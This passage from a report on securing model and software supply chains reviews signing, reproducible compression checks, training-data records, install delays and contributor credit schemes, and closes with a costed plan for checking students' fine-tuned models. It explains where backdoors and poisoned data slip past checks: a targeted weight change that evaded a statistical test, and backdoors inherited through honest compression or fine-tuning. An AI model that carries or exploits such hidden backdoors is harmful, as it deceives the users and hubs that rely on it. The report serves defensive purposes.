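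Signing is also still inconvenient. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking those signatures at download is a manual step. Every fine-tuned or compressed version also needs a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow for signing at every stage with the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte.

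An attack on software packages in 2026 showed the limits of signing. On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. All 84 versions carried valid signed records of their origin. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attacker had got into TanStack's automated build process, so the records named the real project and build service.

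SLSA argues that a stricter build service would have blocked the attack by isolating each build and keeping the signing credentials out of its reach. npm's built-in records don't require this isolation. Even a build service that met the stricter standard could not show that the source code was not malicious. Independent rebuilding would help detect a compromised build service, because a rebuild on separate machines would produce a different file. Simple monitoring could also have helped, since both build runs that published malicious versions had ended in failure.

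Liu and Tsai propose a similar check for compressed models. The person who compresses a model would sign a list of the inputs, including the original weights, the settings and the sample data used to tune the compression. Anyone could then repeat the compression and compare the files. The original weights and any sample data were available for 148 of the 198 repositories they studied. One software setting made the results identical on all the platforms they tried, with almost no loss of quality.

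An exact match would rule out tampering during compression, but a close match would not, because the statistical test that Liu and Tsai tried missed a targeted change to the weights. If the original model had a backdoor, compressing it without tampering would reproduce the backdoor, and the files would still match exactly.

### Records of training data and parent models

A publisher can also sign a record of how they made a model, listing its parent model, datasets and their versions, and training settings. Engineers call this kind of component list a bill of materials. CycloneDX, a standard for such lists, has a version for machine learning.

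These records are mainly useful for tracing damage from poisoned data or backdoors. If a researcher discovers poison in a dataset, a hub could find every model that lists the dataset and warn users. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar for flagged models. They traced derivatives through parent-model tags, then searched application code and found more than 1,200 public applications that referred to the flagged models.

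The main weakness is that publishers write the records themselves. A student may forget to list a dataset, and an attacker would leave out the harmful one. A reviewer could check a record by repeating the training, but this is expensive, and small differences between computers may prevent the resulting model from matching the original exactly.

### Verified identity

Checking a document or enrolment record for each account makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, as people did at curl. Nobody knows how strongly this check deters people from knowingly publishing malicious files, backdoors or poisoned data, because the studies of attacks on model hubs don't compare verified and unverified accounts.

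Identity checks give little protection when an honest person passes on a backdoor or an attacker gets into a trusted project. Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) reports that everyone on the TanStack team used two-factor login and that the attacker stole no npm passwords. All 84 malicious versions still appeared under the project's real identity within six minutes.

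### Waiting before installing

A company can set its software to ignore any new release until it is a few days old. This gives researchers and scanners time to find malware, and the registry time to remove it. Willison (2026) lists seven package managers for JavaScript and Python that added such a setting between September 2025 and February 2026. The update service Depfu had offered one in 2019, but Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Package managers need to cool down* that its purpose then was to reduce the number of updates people had to deal with.

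The blogger daniakash, in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, reviewed 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026. A seven-day delay before installing new releases would probably have blocked 11 of them and reduced the exposure in two more. Developers were likely to have heard of these incidents, so the proportion may be different for attacks in general. Tassio (2026) recommends an eight-day delay, based on detection times and download figures for npm malware.

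Of the five takeovers with the most detailed public accounts, a shorter delay of three days would still have blocked the attack on Junon's packages and both attacks on LiteLLM. Even eight days would not have stopped the other two, on event-stream and XZ, because the malicious versions were available for weeks.

Few projects used a delay on updates when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. By the end of April 2026, only 135 (9%) had set a delay, most often seven days. None had dropped it completely, so the inconvenience seems small. At least 43 had added it because an automated security checker warned them. Dependabot now waits three days by default for updates that are not security fixes, according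 to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. This is partly true. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because the malware crashed a user's computer. But security companies also scan new packages automatically, and one company's alerts exposed the attack on Junon's packages. If everyone waited, detection would depend more on these scanners, and attackers would have more reason to write malware that does nothing for the first week.

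A delay could help with models too. The fake Privacy Filter got all of its reported downloads in under 18 hours. The waiting period would have to restart whenever a publisher changed a file, because an attacker can upload a harmless model and make it dangerous later. Waiting won't reveal a backdoor or poisoned data unless somebody checks for them during that time.

### Giving credit after review

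Companies that sell Drupal services earn credits when their staff contribute to the software. The Drupal Association, the non-profit that supports the project, ranks companies by these credits in a public marketplace, so earning more credits can bring in customers.

Only the maintainers of a Drupal project can grant credit for work on it, so a person has to judge each contribution. This is much stricter than giving credit at upload, but it creates more work. The Drupal Association's *Ensuring a fair Drupal contribution credit system* warns that checking large numbers of superficial contributions can lead to burnout. The association therefore stopped ticking the credit box by default for some kinds of activity, which means a maintainer who does nothing gives no credit.

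Open Source Summer also requires a maintainer's approval, and Hacktoberfest adopted the same rule after spam flooded in on its first day. People can still cheat by finding a lenient reviewer. According to the Drupal Association's *Contribution Credit Weight and Impact on Ranking*, solving an issue in Drupal's core software earns ten credits, and solving one in any other project earns at least one. A company that maintained its own small project could approve ten trivial changes by its staff and earn as much as it would for solving one core issue. A university could prevent this by choosing the reviewers itself.

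The main drawback for newcomers is the wait. A maintainer with a long queue may well start with people they already know, and a student whose contribution is still waiting at the end of term gets no mark.

### Delaying or withdrawing credit

Drupal also takes away credit under the Drupal Association's *Abuse of the Contribution Credit system*, which penalizes companies that submit empty changes, repost other people's work or send in unchecked AI output. After a first warning, the association may cancel credits. After a second warning, it applies negative credits to wipe out the gain, and a third brings a larger deduction and removal from the marketplace, usually for a week to 30 days. A company that continues can be removed for six months or more, and must make 20 proper contributions to return. Individuals mostly get training, sometimes with a temporary block.

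The policy is still a draft and gives no figures on whether the penalties work. Cancelling credit should discourage companies that depend on their ranking, but it has less effect on someone who has already been paid or has graduated. A company could also try to harm a rival with false accusations. A mistaken accusation would hurt newcomers most, because they have no record to point to.

Delaying credit for a week or two would give people time to find some malicious files first, judging by how quickly they find most package malware. Backdoors can stay hidden for much longer, so credit would have to remain revocable for months or years. But if researchers lost credit for any flaw in a model they released, they would have a reason not to report a backdoor they found later. Withdrawing credit only for deception would be better, because honest authors could then report their own mistakes without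 losing it.

### Giving credit for checking and maintenance

Drupal gives credit for more than code. Being a maintainer can earn as much credit as solving a core issue, or more, and this credit does not expire. Organising a local meeting earns 25 credits, and organising a DrupalCon, the project's main conference, earns 220. Any scheme that rewards several kinds of work has to set their relative values, though it is hard to see why one local meeting should be worth two and a half solved core issues.

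Some claims for credit are also hard to verify. The Drupal Association's *Recognizing more types of contribution in the Drupal.org Marketplace* explains that when the association first widened its ranking, it left out the organising of Drupal camps (community conferences) because the only data came from the people claiming the credit. Claims to have reviewed something are also easy to fake, and Drupal's list of abuses includes claiming to have tested a change when one clearly has not. A university could check its reviewers by planting harmless errors in some submissions and giving full credit only to reviewers who found them.

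When false reports overwhelmed curl's bug bounty, some people suggested charging a small fee for each report. In *The pressure* and earlier posts, Stenberg rejects this because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. He would prefer that companies using curl pay for support, so the project could hire more developers.

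Beginners can rarely find a subtle security flaw, so credit for reviewing could favour experts. But beginners can check that a dataset exists, or repeat a compression and compare the results. Credit for these tasks would increase the time spent on checking without needing much attention from experts.

### Caps and popularity counts

A cap limits how much credit one person can earn, or how much work they can submit at once. Even with unitaryHACK's limit on open pull requests, some maintainers had more work than they expected. Stenberg would like reporting sites to offer both a limit on how often someone can submit and a minimum account age.

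A cap works best where identities are verified, and it hardly affects a beginner with one model to submit. A minimum account age is much harder on newcomers, and an attacker can get around it by hijacking an old account.

Drupal gives more credit for work on projects that more websites report using, but none for downloads or likes. For example, an issue counts for three credits if 300,000 sites use the project and ten if a million do. The Drupal Association's *Contribution credit tune up* describes how the organisers strengthened this weighting in response to concerns about gaming.

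A million working websites are harder to fake than a million downloads, but weighting credit by use also encourages people to send small changes to the most popular projects and ignore the rest. Open Source Summer was designed to prevent this "stampede", which could leave packages like event-stream with even less help. Ignoring downloads and likes helps newcomers, who have few followers, but the weighting puts them at a disadvantage again unless a popular project accepts their work.

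### One student's model

Suppose a university course has 200 students, each of whom submits a fine-tuned model for credit. One student trained a small open-weight model on a public dataset of 100,000 short examples. The table estimates how much work it would take to check all 200 submissions. It assumes that each student used a different dataset of this size, that investigating a scanner's false alarm or checking a record takes ten minutes, and that reading an example takes five seconds.

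| Check | Cost for 200 models | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| University login and a signature on the whole release | Very little, since the university already knows its students | Changes made after submission |
| Weights-only format | Very little | Most malicious files |
| File scanners and ModelShield | About an hour on one computer and two hours of staff time | Malicious files that remain |
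| Record of parent model, dataset and settings | 33 hours | Missing or inconsistent information |
| Comparison of weights with the parent model | About four false alarms to investigate | Some backdoors added during fine-tuning |
| Reading 1,000 examples from each dataset | 278 hours | Some poisoned data |
| Reading every example | Nearly 28,000 hours | More of the poisoned data |

The university could manage the first five checks. Staff could not spend 278 hours reading samples, but each student could read 1,000 examples from a classmate's dataset in under an hour and a half and earn part of their mark for doing so. If 250 of the 100,000 examples were poisoned, the student reading them would probably see at least one, but might not recognise it.

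The student would earn credit if the model passed the automatic checks and a classmate chosen by the staff confirmed the record and the test results. Each student could submit one model, and likes and downloads would not count. The university would confirm the mark at the end of term and withdraw it only for deception. It could also give students a small bonus for reporting a flaw in any released model, including their own.

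These rules would stop most malicious files and make cheating harder. The largest remaining risk is that an honest student uses poisoned data that looks ordinary, or starts from a parent model that already has a backdoor. In either case the signature would be valid and the record accurate. Comparing the model's weights with the parent's could not reveal an inherited backdoor.

The staff could reduce this risk by approving a short list of parent models and datasets. With five datasets instead of 200, reading 1,000 examples from each would take about seven hours in total, so they would have time to read far more. But if they missed the poison in one dataset, about 40 students might train on it.

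The university could also give credit for the work without requiring students to publish it. The students would learn the same skills, and most of the models would never reach a hub. Staff could then spend more time checking the few models that students wanted to release.
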